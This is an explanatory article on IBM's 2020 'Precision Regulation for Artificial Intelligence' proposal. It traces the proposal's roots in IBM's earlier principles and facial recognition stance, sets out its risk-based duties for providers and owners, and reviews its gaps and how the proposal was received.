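# IBM's 2020 proposal "Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence"

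## Where did the proposal come from, and who wrote it?

"Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" is a short policy paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc that IBM published on 21 January 2020. They asked governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) according to the risk of each use rather than write one set of rules for the whole technology. A system that helps a bank decide on loans, for example, would face stricter rules than one that sorts holiday photographs, even if the software is much the same. IBM called this approach "precision regulation", a name it had already used for proposals on two other subjects.

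### Company principles, 2017 and 2018

The paper grew out of a set of voluntary promises. On 17 January 2017, Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, outlined three "principles for the cognitive era" to the company's employees (Zillman, 2017, *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*). "Cognitive" was her preferred word for AI. That month she also presented the principles at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland.

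The three principles in IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* were purpose, transparency and skills. Under purpose, IBM promised to build systems that extend human abilities and remain under human control. Under transparency, it promised to make clear when and why it was applying AI, where a system's data and expertise came from, and how it had trained the system. Under skills, it promised to help students and workers prepare for the new kinds of job. IBM asked nothing of governments in this text and did not mention bias.

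IBM followed with a longer set, the Principles for Trust and Transparency, in May 2018, according to *Trust and Responsibility. Earned and Practiced Daily* by IBM executive Guillermo Miranda (2019). There were again three principles: AI exists to augment human intelligence; data and insights belong to whoever creates them; and new technology, including AI, must be transparent and explainable. Skills moved under the first principle, and data ownership, a sub-point in 2017, became a principle of its own.

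Under the third principle, IBM repeated its promises about disclosure and training data and added two more. It conceded that nobody can fully eliminate bias, and promised to keep testing its systems and looking for better data. It also said it supported policies that would let people understand how an AI system had reached a conclusion.

In the 2018 text, unlike its predecessor, IBM took many positions on public policy, mostly asking governments to hold back. It opposed taxes on automation, the weakening of encryption, and laws that force companies to keep data inside a country's borders. On cybersecurity, it favoured voluntary best practice and flexible risk management, modelled on the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Hagemann and Leclerc turned to the same agency for AI two years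 later.

### A scalpel for the consumer platforms

In March 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Rometty distanced IBM from that sort of business the same month, telling an audience, "Our business model is not about monetizing that" (Fortune, 2018).

Rometty urged lawmakers to act on this distinction in Brussels on 26 November 2018. She told an audience of senior European Union officials that the real problem was the irresponsible handling of personal data by "a few dominant consumer-facing platform companies". Fortune's *A ‘Trust Crisis’* quotes her as saying that governments should therefore use "a regulatory scalpel, not a sledgehammer", and spare the more responsible parts of the digital economy. She also asked for more transparency in AI and an end to the immunity that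 European law gave platforms for what their users post. The Drum's *IBM chief Ginni Rometty calls for greater regulation of consumer tech giants* (2018) reports that she added that the "weakest link" should not define the digital economy.

IBM stores and processes data for banks, hospitals and governments under contracts that those clients negotiate. Rometty's stated argument for drawing this line was that the balance of power in such markets is different. The argument has some merit, since a bank has lawyers and can take its business elsewhere, while the user of a social network mostly clicks "accept". But the line also suited IBM financially, because rules written for companies that harvest consumer data would have cost it very little if they covered only Google and Facebook rather than everybody.

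In July 2019 Hagemann used the term "precision regulation" in an essay on Section 230, the American statute that protects online services from liability for what their users publish. IBM proposed that a service should keep this protection only if it took "reasonable care" to curb illegal activity, an idea that Hagemann credited to the law professors Danielle Citron and Ben Wittes. The duty would fall only on companies that make content available to the public and have the means and the right to moderate it, so it would largely exempt firms that rent servers to other businesses. Insurance Journal's *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook* (2019) noted that the plan would mostly affect social media and change less for companies such as IBM. Zawya suggested that IBM's motive was defensive, since a cruder change to the law could have reached well beyond the platforms.

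AI was a harder case for IBM because IBM sold it. The company's revenue had been falling since Rometty took over in 2012, and it was counting on AI and cloud services to reverse the decline. Distinguishing between uses of AI might protect IBM from a general AI law in a way that distinguishing between good and bad kinds of company would not.

### Facial recognition

IBM drew that second line in public on 5 November 2019, the date Business Recorder gives for an essay by Hagemann and Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy officer. Several American cities, San Francisco among them, had begun to ban or restrict facial recognition. Montgomery and Hagemann replied, in IBM's *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*, that the label covers three different kinds of system:

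- Face detection finds that a picture contains a face, without identifying anyone. A city can use it to count people at a crossing.
- Facial authentication compares one face with one stored profile, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it.
- Facial matching compares one face with a whole database. Police use it to look for suspects or missing children.

A ban on "facial recognition" covers all three. Montgomery and Hagemann thought it made no sense to apply the same rule to a smartphone and a police body camera, and warned that the city bans might deny travellers faster boarding or slow the identification of disaster victims. They wanted to restrict particular uses and users instead. They would have banned mass surveillance and racial profiling outright, and they thought sellers must be held accountable for supplying matching systems to regimes known for human rights violations.

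They made three proposals. The first was that organisations should get a person's agreement before using facial recognition to confirm who they are, social networks should ask before scanning photographs for a user's face, and shops whose advertising screens guess the age or sex of passers-by should put up a notice. The second was to add facial recognition, especially one-to-many matching, to the US government's list of products that need export controls. The third was that the Justice Department or state attorneys general should require police forces to publish regular reports on their use of the technology, and that police should keep a human involved at suitable points in an investigation. The export proposal comes closest to regulating the technology itself because it would list a type of product, although the controls would still depend on the buyer's country and purpose.

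Not everyone accepted that this was a middle way. Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California told Axios in *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019) that the proposal would clear the way for an "authoritarian technology" that the public and elected legislatures opposed. Axios also pointed out that the companies stood to gain from an open market. Montgomery was fairly frank about the connection, saying that without public trust there would be calls for bans. Cagle's objection challenges the whole approach, because rules about permitted uses come too late if the danger lies in the mere existence of a network of cameras that can recognise anybody. IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition in 2020.

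### What changed between the principles and the paper

Hagemann and Leclerc cited the 2018 principles in the paper and declared it "past time to move from principles to policy". They also argued that a reporting duty similar to the one IBM had proposed for police forces should apply to AI in general.

| Subject | Principles of May 2018 | Paper of January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | AI should augment human intelligence and not replace it | No such principle, though the level of automation counts towards a system's risk |
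| Data ownership | Clients own their data and the insights drawn from it | Absent |
| Disclosure | IBM will make clear when and why it applies AI | Companies should disclose a system's purpose, in proportion to its risk |
| Explanation | IBM supports policies that help people understand an AI system's conclusions | Systems with significant effects on individuals should be able to explain their conclusions |
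| Bias | IBM continually tests its own systems | Every organisation involved should test, before release and during use |
| Levels of risk | None | A first assessment for every system, a detailed one for high-risk uses |
| Roles | None | Different expectations for "providers" and "owners" |
| Governments | Improve education and retraining; leave encryption and data flows alone | Convene work on standards, support test sites, reward companies that adopt standards |

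"Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes between providers, which contribute research, tools or programming interfaces for building AI systems, and owners, which train, control, operate or own a model in commercial use. Hagemann had taken a similar approach in the July 2019 essay on online content, placing responsibility on the companies best able to act.

The two principles that the proposal left out were perhaps the least suited to legislation. "Augment, don't replace" is a design philosophy that an inspector could not easily check, and client ownership of data is a term in IBM's contracts. IBM kept both as company principles, at least for a time. Its current principles refer to "human capabilities", and "responsible data governance" has replaced data ownership.

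IBM changed some of its earlier positions in the 2020 proposal. In 2018 it had promised, without qualification, to reveal the major sources of data behind its systems. In 2020 it proposed that organisations keep audit trails of their training data, which they did not necessarily have to publish, and it allowed that low-risk systems might need less disclosure. The proposal also dropped the forbidden uses listed in the facial recognition essay. Hagemann and Leclerc insisted that whatever anti-discrimination law prohibits should stay prohibited when a machine is involved, but they named no other use of AI that governments should ban. However, the 2020 proposals covered every company that builds or runs AI systems, whereas the 2018 promises were voluntary and applied only to IBM.

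### The authors and their employer

Hagemann and Leclerc co-directed the IBM Policy Lab, which had a soft launch in November 2019, according to VentureBeat. IBM described the Lab as a forum that brings together thinkers from government, universities and industry. ASME, an American engineering society that later invited Hagemann to speak, called it an internal think tank. Both men belonged to IBM's Government and Regulatory Affairs team, so the paper presents IBM's position rather than independent research.

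Leclerc, based in Brussels, had joined IBM in 2015 and led its EU affairs team. Before that he was a policy director at Digitaleurope, a trade association for the technology industry, and from 2006 to 2013 he managed an association that represented the music industry in Brussels. While at IBM he also chaired a policy committee at BSA, the software industry's lobby group, and was a vice-chair of the digital policy committee at AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Brussels.

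Hagemann was based in Washington and had worked in think tanks, as director of technology policy at the Niskanen Center and then as a senior policy fellow at the International Center for Law & Economics. He was known for his writing on "soft law", arrangements that create real expectations about how companies should behave but that no court or agency can directly enforce. Typical examples are guidance documents, voluntary standards and codes of best practice. In an essay for the American Action Forum, *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”* (2019), Hagemann argued that regulators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good detailed rules for it. He thought an agency should instead gather companies, academics and civil society groups to agree on norms, and keep its formal powers in reserve. His chief example was the US Department of Transportation's guidance on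 self-driving cars.

He acknowledged complaints from conservatives that soft law lets agencies extend their reach, and from progressives that it fails to restrain companies left to regulate themselves. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2019), he, Jennifer Huddleston and Adam Thierer nonetheless predicted that soft law would become the norm for a great many technologies "for better or worse". The 2020 paper's reliance on agreed standards, with government as convener, closely matches this earlier work.

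### January 2020

According to IBM (2020), the company released the paper on a Tuesday, together with an opinion survey it had commissioned, and formally launched the Policy Lab in Davos the next day. Rometty hosted a panel there called "Walking the Tech Tightrope: How to Balance Trust with Innovation", with Joe Kaeser, the chief executive of Siemens; Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff at the White House; and José Ángel Gurría, the secretary-general of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles Hagemann and Leclerc had cited with approval. Julia Chatterley of CNN moderated, according to IBM.

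Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic were then deciding what to do about AI. In *Political Guidelines*, her programme as candidate for president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. Her Commission took office on 1 December 2019 (EU Reporter, *A Union that strives for more*), which put the deadline in early March. A leaked draft of the Commission's plans already mentioned binding rules for "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport. IBM's proposal focused on individual uses of AI rather than whole sectors. A hospital's appointment calendar and its cancer-detection software, for example, belong to the same sector, but their failures would have very different consequences.

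The White House, by contrast, was urging restraint in regulating AI. According to the law firm Covington (2020), it had released draft guidance for federal agencies on 7 January and opened it to 60 days of public comment. In that draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Russell Vought (2020) instructed agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach", to weigh the risks of an AI application against its benefits, and to consider whether they needed new rules at all. American Action Forum's *Trump Administration Outlines Approach to Regulating AI* (2020) approvingly called this "light-touch". Parts of the guidance are close to IBM's paper. Vought also wanted regulation in proportion to risk, preferred voluntary standards, and suggested pilot programmes with legal safe harbours.

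The likeness is not very surprising. Brody and Carville (2020) reported in *The next frontier in tech policy* that IBM had been working with the Trump administration on AI regulation since the previous summer, and had also advised the European expert group that warned against needlessly prescriptive rules. They wrote that IBM wanted rules stricter than industry would write for itself and milder than governments might impose alone. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told them that if companies said no or did nothing, governments would eventually react to some scandal, and "then you will get more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation".

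## What did the paper ask of companies and governments?

Hagemann and Leclerc fitted their whole framework into about three pages. IBM wanted policy on AI to rest on three pillars:

- Accountability: how much a company must answer for depends on the risk of the application and on the company's part in supplying or running it.
- Transparency: people should be able to find out where a company uses AI, how it uses it, and why the system reached a given result.
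- Fairness and security: companies test for bias before they release a system and again during its use, especially if it decides automatically or carries a high risk.

Five duties for companies and three requests to governments follow from these pillars. The requirements of each duty depend on the company's role and the risk of the system.

### Providers and owners

Hagemann and Leclerc distinguished providers from owners so that responsibility would fall on whoever is better placed to protect privacy and civil liberties and to prevent harm. A firm that sells modelling software to a bank cannot see which customers the bank turns away. The bank can, but it cannot repair a fault in the firm's code. A company can be both provider and owner, as a bank would be if it wrote its own software and used it to decide on loans.

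The OECD's AI principles call on governments to ease the passage of trustworthy AI from research to deployment. "Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" quotes this as support for the idea that each stage carries a different accountability. The support is rather thin, because the quoted sentence is about getting AI into use smoothly and the idea about accountability is IBM's own reading of it.

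Most of the duties apply to both providers and owners. Only owners have to give users documentation, make sure that their use of a system complies with existing law, and keep monitoring or retesting many of their models after release. No duty applies to providers alone. This arrangement would have been convenient for IBM as a seller of AI tools, although the company would have counted as an owner of any model that it trained or operated commercially itself.

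### Grading the risk

Every provider and owner would begin with a quick assessment of how much harm its system could do. Hagemann and Leclerc listed four things to consider:

- the intended use;
- the end user, meaning the person or organisation that works with the system;
- how heavily that user relies on it;
- how much of the decision the system takes automatically, and how much a person still decides.

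If the first assessment points to a high risk, the company carries out a second, more detailed one. It must document the process in detail, make the record auditable, and keep it for a minimum period. For some low-risk systems, a cursory look is enough.

Hagemann and Leclerc did not explain how to weigh the four factors against each other. A spam filter is fully automatic but mostly harmless, while a system that only advises can do great damage if its users always follow the advice. They wrote that oversight should depend on the severity and likelihood of harm, the usual definition of risk, but gave no method for estimating either.

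The paper is also somewhat unclear about who the end user is. When a bank scores loan applications, the loan officer uses and relies on the system, but the applicant suffers if it is wrong. The applicant's interests count only under the general question about potential harm. In the duty to explain decisions, Hagemann and Leclerc treated "end-user" and "consumer" as the same person.

### The five duties

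#### Name a lead AI ethics official

Hagemann and Leclerc asked providers and owners of AI systems to each put one person in charge of trustworthy AI. That person would be responsible for the company's internal guidance and for bodies such as an ethics board, which would oversee risk assessments and plans for reducing harm. The proposal did not require this official to be independent of the people who sell the product, or to have the power to stop a release.

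IBM already had both an official and a board. It appointed a global leader for AI ethics in 2015, according to IBM (2024), and gave its AI Ethics Board a mandate in 2019. A committee of senior executives oversees the board and helps decide how much risk the company will accept. Trained employees in the business units, called "focal points", review proposed projects first and refer the difficult ones to the board. A looser network of employees promotes the company's ethical principles within their own teams.

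A review covers the type of data behind a system, where and by whom it will be used, and whether somebody could use it for a harmful purpose other than the intended one. The first assessment in the 2020 paper is similar but doesn't include the question about misuse. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery, who then co-chaired IBM's AI ethics board, told a US Senate subcommittee that the board had been central to IBM's decision to withdraw its general-purpose facial recognition products.

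IBM has since renamed its AI ethics board the Responsible Technology Board and widened its mission to other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing. Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi chair the board, which remains internal. All the members IBM quoted in its 2024 report worked for the company, including the general manager for data and AI software products. The facial recognition case suggests that such a board can affect what a company sells, but IBM did not disclose in the report how many projects the board had refused.

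#### Apply different rules to different risks

This duty consists of the two assessments described above. It also affects the other four duties, since a company with a low-risk system could do less to meet each of them.

#### Disclose the use of AI

"Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" says companies should make the purpose of an AI system clear to consumers and other businesses. They would not have to reveal source code, trade secrets or other intellectual property, which Hagemann and Leclerc presented as an advantage over rival transparency proposals.

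In its press release the next day, IBM put the matter more strongly: "No one should be tricked into interacting with AI." The paper allows less disclosure for low-risk systems, so the owner of a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries, which is probably low-risk, might not have to disclose that it is AI. The press release makes no such exception. By 2023 Montgomery was asking Congress for more than either, including a requirement that developers disclose technical information about a model's performance and its training data.

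#### Explain significant decisions

A system whose decisions or recommendations could significantly affect individuals should be able to explain how and why it reached a particular conclusion. Organisations would therefore keep audit trails, records that let somebody trace a result back to the training data and the data entered in the individual case.

Owners and operators would also provide documentation that the relevant user can understand. Hagemann and Leclerc gave three examples: confidence measures (the estimated likelihood that a result is correct), levels of procedural regularity (roughly, how consistently the system applies the same procedure to everyone) and error analysis (where and how often it goes wrong). They qualified this with "as appropriate", which would give owners some room to decide what to provide.

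IBM has promoted "fact sheets" as a format for such documentation. A fact sheet records a model's purpose, performance, datasets and other characteristics. It describes the model in general, so someone rejected on the basis of the model's output would still need an explanation of that decision.

#### Test for bias

*Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* says that all organisations involved in developing an AI system share some responsibility for its fairness and security. They should test it for bias, robustness and security before sale or deployment and again once it is in operation, and fix any problems they find. In TechTarget's *IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*, Hagemann said companies should test early in development and regularly after that.

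Retesting matters because, according to IBM, bias can come from the algorithm, from the data, or from using a system in an unexpected setting or on communities that its designers did not consider. In Brody and Carville's housing example, past discrimination may have skewed zip codes and mortgage rates, so an algorithm that relies on them can disadvantage African Americans. Removing race from the data would not solve this, because zip codes partly reveal race.

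Hagemann and Leclerc did not define fairness or say how large a difference between groups would count as bias. They left both to agreed definitions, best practices and global standards, so much of what the fifth duty required depended on work they wanted governments to organise. They thought good testing did not need new and "potentially cumbersome" rules specific to AI.

### Three requests to governments

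"Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" first asked governments to choose or recognise bodies that could bring interested parties together to write definitions, benchmarks and standards for AI. It suggested NIST in the United States and CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, and called such bodies "co-regulatory mechanisms", in which industry and government would share the work. Speaking to TechTarget, Hagemann also mentioned the International Organization for Standardization and CEN, CENELEC's sister body. These organisations can agree on how to measure bias, but they do not police companies that use AI.

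The second request was for money and support for AI testbeds, controlled environments where people from different disciplines can try out systems and develop ways to evaluate them. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted governments to help affected communities and organisations that serve minorities take part. This is the only part of the framework that gives people affected by AI decisions a say in how to judge the systems. They would help develop the tests but would have no vote on whether a bank, for example, could use a particular model.

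Third, IBM asked governments to reward companies that voluntarily adopt recognised standards and obtain certification. One possible reward was a liability safe harbour, a legal protection that would depend on how closely a company followed the standards and whether it had certified its compliance. IBM's Chris Padilla told Brody and Carville that compliance might also become a selling point.

A safe harbour gives companies a reason to test their systems before they have to. People harmed by a certified system may be worse off, because the protection limits what they can claim. Hagemann and Leclerc did not say which kinds of claim it would cover. They insisted that discriminatory outcomes are never acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with a safe harbour against discrimination claims, but they did not rule one out.

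Alongside its three requests, "Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" relied on existing anti-discrimination law. IBM was optimistic about removing bias from automated decisions, arguing that correcting a statistical fault in a model may be easier than correcting a person's prejudice.

How much protection this gives depends on the law, which has since become less certain for American lending. Regulators had long used "disparate impact", the idea that a rule can be discriminatory if it harms one group much more than others, even if nobody intended it. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to stop using it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and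 Discouragement Standards* (2026), gave 21 July 2026 as the effective date and thought it unclear whether the courts would agree with the bureau. Statistical tests look for this kind of unintended bias, so a bank may now have less legal reason to run one.

### An illustration: a bank and a restaurant app

The following invented example applies the paper's steps in order. A bank uses a software vendor's toolkit to train a model that scores loan applications. Another company runs an app that recommends restaurants. Montgomery drew a similar contrast in 2023 between a chatbot that suggests restaurants and a system that supports credit decisions.

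The vendor is a provider because it contributes a tool, and the bank is an owner because it trains and operates the model. The bank's first assessment would presumably rate the system as high-risk, because a wrong score can stop somebody from buying a home and a busy loan officer may simply follow it. The app's owner would probably rate its system as low-risk, since a bad recommendation leads to a disappointing evening and the diner can ignore it.

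| Duty | Toolkit vendor | Bank | Restaurant app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics official | Names one | Names one | Names one |
| Risk assessment | Assesses the uses it intends the toolkit for | Makes a first assessment, then a detailed one that it documents and keeps | Makes a first assessment, perhaps a cursory one |
| Disclosure | Tells the bank what the toolkit is for | Tells applicants what it uses the model for | Perhaps little or nothing |
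| Explanation | Keeps records of any training data it supplies | Keeps audit trails, explains results and documents likely errors | Probably nothing |
| Bias testing | Tests the toolkit before sale and afterwards | Tests the model before launch and keeps monitoring it | Tests in proportion to the risk |

The vendor is in the most awkward position because it has to assess a tool by its intended use, but the bank decides on the actual use. The vendor can still state the tool's limits. IBM's own bias-testing toolkit is an example. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, presented it as a free package of fairness measures and bias-reducing algorithms, and gave mortgage lending as one of the high-stakes uses that made such work necessary. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), IBM advises using it only for allocation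 or risk assessment problems in which the protected characteristics, such as sex or race, are well defined. Credit scoring fits that description if the bank knows those characteristics for the people in its test data.

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, and the model approves 600 in the first group and 420 in the second. The second group's approval rate is 70% of the first's, which looks like bias. The model would still be fair by another measure if it had approved everyone who would repay and no one else. The bank cannot easily check this, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The paper would require the bank to test its model and take remedial action "as needed", but the bank cannot tell from these figures alone whether any is needed.

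Different people also need different explanations of a result. IBM's *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a loan officer who can check a recommendation to approve an applicant, Alice, by looking at similar people the bank approved earlier. Another applicant, Bob, wants an explanation based on his own profile. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) adds the bank's data scientist, who may need to understand how the model behaves as a whole. A single document would probably not meet all three people's needs.

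A poor recommendation from the restaurant app does diners little harm, but a restaurant that the app consistently ranks too low could lose much of its business. The company will miss this risk if it considers only its end users when grading the app.

### What the text leaves open

Hagemann and Leclerc set no threshold between low and high risk and did not list high-risk uses. Credit scoring is easy to grade, but two honest companies could disagree about a system that sorts job applications for a human recruiter, or one that sets insurance prices. In 2023, Montgomery asked Congress for clear guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, so that AI developers and users would know which requirements applied to them.

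The paper proposed no penalties for companies that failed to meet its five duties. Two months earlier, in an essay on facial recognition, IBM had said that companies that ignored its proposed notice and consent rules should face "the full force of regulatory enforcement". Hagemann and Leclerc also named no agency to receive the assessments or act on a bad one.

Some of this vagueness is normal for proposals of this kind. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) compared food safety rules in the European Union with financial regulation in Australia and concluded that scholars and officials do not agree on what "risk-based" means. People use the term for any system that uses an analysis of risk to inform regulatory decisions. A three-page proposal could reasonably leave the details to legislators and standards bodies.

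A more serious weakness is that each company grades its own risk. It makes sense for the company to make the first assessment, since it knows the system best and no regulator could examine every AI product in advance. But grading risk takes judgement as well as knowledge. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, cites the view that risk is "a design decision" shaped by social and cultural values. A bank may sincerely regard a slightly higher refusal rate in one district as a small matter even if the people who live there disagree.

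The bank also saves money if the grade is low. It could reason that its loan officers make the final decision and do not rely much on the score, so a cursory assessment is enough. Hagemann and Leclerc would require detailed, auditable records only for high-risk uses, so an outsider who later suspected that the bank had graded its model too low might find few records to check.

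## Was it a call for binding rules, and how was it received?

"Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" was only partly a call for binding rules. Hagemann and Leclerc asked for regulation and thought the law should make companies disclose some uses of AI. But they hoped voluntary standards would lead companies to test for bias, and they did not say which of the other duties should become law. IBM went further in its press release a day later, asking for government spot checks on high-risk uses.

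### The paper and the press release

Some journalists read the paper as a call for legislation. VentureBeat described precision regulation as laws that would require companies to develop and operate trustworthy systems. For addressing bias, however, Hagemann and Leclerc preferred agreed standards to "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements".

"Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" words some duties more strongly than others. Disclosure comes closest to a legal obligation, since the paper calls for something like its proposed reporting rule for police facial recognition to "be required of AI more generally". It expresses hope for a "market environment" that favours appointing an ethics official, which is an odd way to describe a post required by law. It also calls the duties "expectations", a word that may be deliberate given Hagemann's earlier work on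 soft law.

In its press release of 22 January, IBM called for "co-regulation" of higher-risk uses, in which companies carry out the testing and "government conducts spot checks for compliance". The paper contains no such proposal. Hagemann and Leclerc had used nearly the same term in it for something milder, the work of bodies such as NIST and CENELEC in bringing people together to write standards.

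| Subject | Paper, 21 January | Press release, 22 January |
|---|---|---|
| Bias testing | Standards and incentives | The same duty to test, with government spot checks for higher-risk uses |
| Co-regulation | Standards bodies convene industry and others | Companies test and government checks |
| Low-risk uses | May need less disclosure | No exception to the rule that AI should not trick people |
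| Records of risk assessments | Detailed and auditable for high-risk uses | Absent |
| Liability safe harbour | A possible reward for following standards | Absent |

NIST and CENELEC do not police companies, so someone else would have to enforce any standard that a law or contract made binding, and the paper does not say who. IBM's press release assigns the spot checks to "government" without saying which part.

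Under the paper, the bank with the loan-scoring model would have an incentive to test the model against a recognised standard, because certification might protect it from some lawsuits. If it didn't test the model, anti-discrimination law would still apply, but somebody would first have to notice that the model was treating applicants unfairly. Under the press release, an official could ask for the test results and find out that the bank hadn't done any testing.

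Spot checks are fairly cheap because officials examine only a sample of companies, and the rest have a reason to test in case they are checked later. For the checks to work, inspectors also need records to examine, which the paper's proposals would provide for high-risk uses, and companies must face some consequence for failing. IBM proposed no such consequence in either document and did not explain why the two documents differed. It first proposed in 2023 that existing agencies enforce the rules.

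### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Chris Padilla gave mostly tactical reasons for acting before a scandal led to prescriptive rules. He told Brody and Carville that AI was not yet where Facebook had been after Cambridge Analytica, "so I don't think it's too late to try this approach". He added that following the standards might help a company reduce its legal liability and attract customers.

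This is easy to read as self-interest. A company that helps write a standard can make sure its own products meet it, and a safe harbour would reduce what it might owe to people those products harm. IBM also needed the attention. Brody and Carville noted that it had trailed the rest of the technology industry for years and that leading the debate on AI rules could make it prominent again.

Large companies may also gain from regulation because small ones cannot afford to comply. Kharpal (2020), in *Big Tech's calls for more regulation offers a chance*, made this criticism of the technology companies at Davos, including IBM. Kharpal's example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which cost so much to comply with that it helped Google and Facebook strengthen their hold on European advertising.

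The argument fits IBM's proposal less well than it fits the GDPR. A start-up with a restaurant app would have had to do little more than make a cursory assessment and name an official. But a start-up that scored loans would have needed much the same tests and records as a large bank's supplier, and perhaps a certificate too.

There is also a good case for the policy on its merits. Legislators who act during a scandal tend to write rules for that scandal, and it makes sense to work out how to measure bias before a court or regulator has to decide whether a model is biased. Companies that buy AI benefit from knowing the rules early. Traci Gusher of the consulting firm KPMG told TechTarget that organisations expected regulation and wanted to know what form it would take so they could prepare.

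The two readings are compatible, and the terms of the proposal matter more than IBM's motives. Spot checks would have imposed costs on IBM and its clients, while a safe harbour would have saved them money. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had little reason to invite inspections, but the proposal did not name an inspector, so the invitation did not commit IBM to much.

### Reactions in 2020

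Most reporters treated the proposal as one of several similar announcements. The day before it appeared, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, had written in the Financial Times that AI needed regulation. The Washington Post's *Google's Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020) called supporting regulation the "hottest trend" among Silicon Valley executives, provided that the rules were "written on their terms".

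The companies wanted different things. Pichai asked for a global framework but reminded lawmakers that existing rules might already cover many cases, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech CEOs in Davos dodge issues by warning audiences about AI*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the world should not wait for the technology to mature. CIO Dive noted that the two disagreed about a five-year ban on facial recognition that the European Commission was considering. Pichai was open to a moratorium, while Smith opposed the ban. IBM's proposal was more detailed than these statements.

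Few people outside IBM seem to have published a view of the paper itself. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks how companies affect human rights, posted extracts without comment under the title *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*. A White House aide and the head of the OECD sat on Rometty's Davos panel, but taking part did not mean they endorsed the proposal. Most named reactions concern the technology companies as a group, or facial recognition, and show no consensus for or against IBM's framework.

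The friendliest response came from Martin Sokalski, also of KPMG, who told TechTarget that the technology companies' calls for regulation appeared genuine. He thought people did not trust AI because they could not understand how it reached its results, and that regulation might help. He did not expect binding global rules within a decade. KPMG sells advice on managing technology risks, so it also had a commercial interest in the matter.

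Sherman (2020) was more suspicious. In Wired's *Big Tech Wants Government Regulation*, Sherman accepted that some of the companies might mean well but saw a "sharp corporate twist" in their proposals, and named IBM's panel as an example. One complaint was that companies draw attention to a particular technology, such as facial recognition, and away from how they develop and use it. This doesn't fit IBM very well, since Rometty's first rule was to "regulate use of technology, not the technology itself" (quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Tech Giants' New Appeal to Governments*, 2020). Sherman's worry about the collection of personal data is better founded, because Hagemann and Leclerc wanted companies to keep records of their training data but proposed no new limit on what companies could collect.

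Sherman also objected to letting companies set the agenda at all, because citizens cannot vote technology executives out of office. Stefan Heumann, of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, similarly told the South China Morning Post that companies should not have to choose between their ethical principles and their profits, so political institutions needed to set and enforce the rules. IBM's paper calls only loosely for such rules and does not provide for their enforcement.

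Critics of facial recognition were harsher. In March, *Tech Firms Seek to Head Off Bans on Facial Recognition* (Tracy, 2020) mentioned IBM's call for "precision regulations" alongside bills that Microsoft supported. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, said that industry-backed rules would let companies "continue selling and profiting from these technologies, more or less unhindered". Her remark applies to IBM's position on facial recognition, but not necessarily to its five duties for AI in general.

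A challenge from the opposite direction came from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours light regulation. Its *AI Regulation and the Administration* (2020), published two days after IBM's paper, argues that AI built for a specific task raises no new regulatory issues, because society would already have restricted the task if it wanted to, and the method hardly matters. This is close to IBM's own reasoning about uses, but it leads to the conclusion that AI needs no special rules. One answer is that a ban on discriminatory lending does not by itself require lenders to tell applicants that a model scored them or why it turned them down. That answer supports binding duties to disclose and explain.

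Experts disagreed widely about binding rules in their responses to the European Commission's consultation on its February 2020 AI white paper. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, welcomed the effort to make AI trustworthy and safe. The Center for Data Innovation's *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper* (2020) called the planned requirements unrealistic and warned that they would slow innovation. Both were responding to the Commission, not to IBM.

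Analysts and former executives who spoke to The Wall Street Journal suggested judging the companies' sincerity by whether they would support substantive legislation once somebody proposed it. The Journal had reason to be doubtful, because Facebook, Google and Microsoft had all spent heavily to shape a California privacy law, and companies had kept out a broader right for consumers to sue.

### What did the public think?

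IBM supported its proposal with a survey it had commissioned from the polling company Morning Consult. Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020) reports the answers of 3,259 adults surveyed online between 8 and 13 January 2020 in the United States, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, then still an EU member. Morning Consult weighted the results to match each country's population and gave margins of error of three percentage points for the United States and two for Europe.

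IBM found that 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation. Only 7% and 9%, respectively, preferred "broad regulation", and the remaining 31% and 21% were unsure. Within Europe, support ranged from 63% in France and Germany to 75% in Italy.

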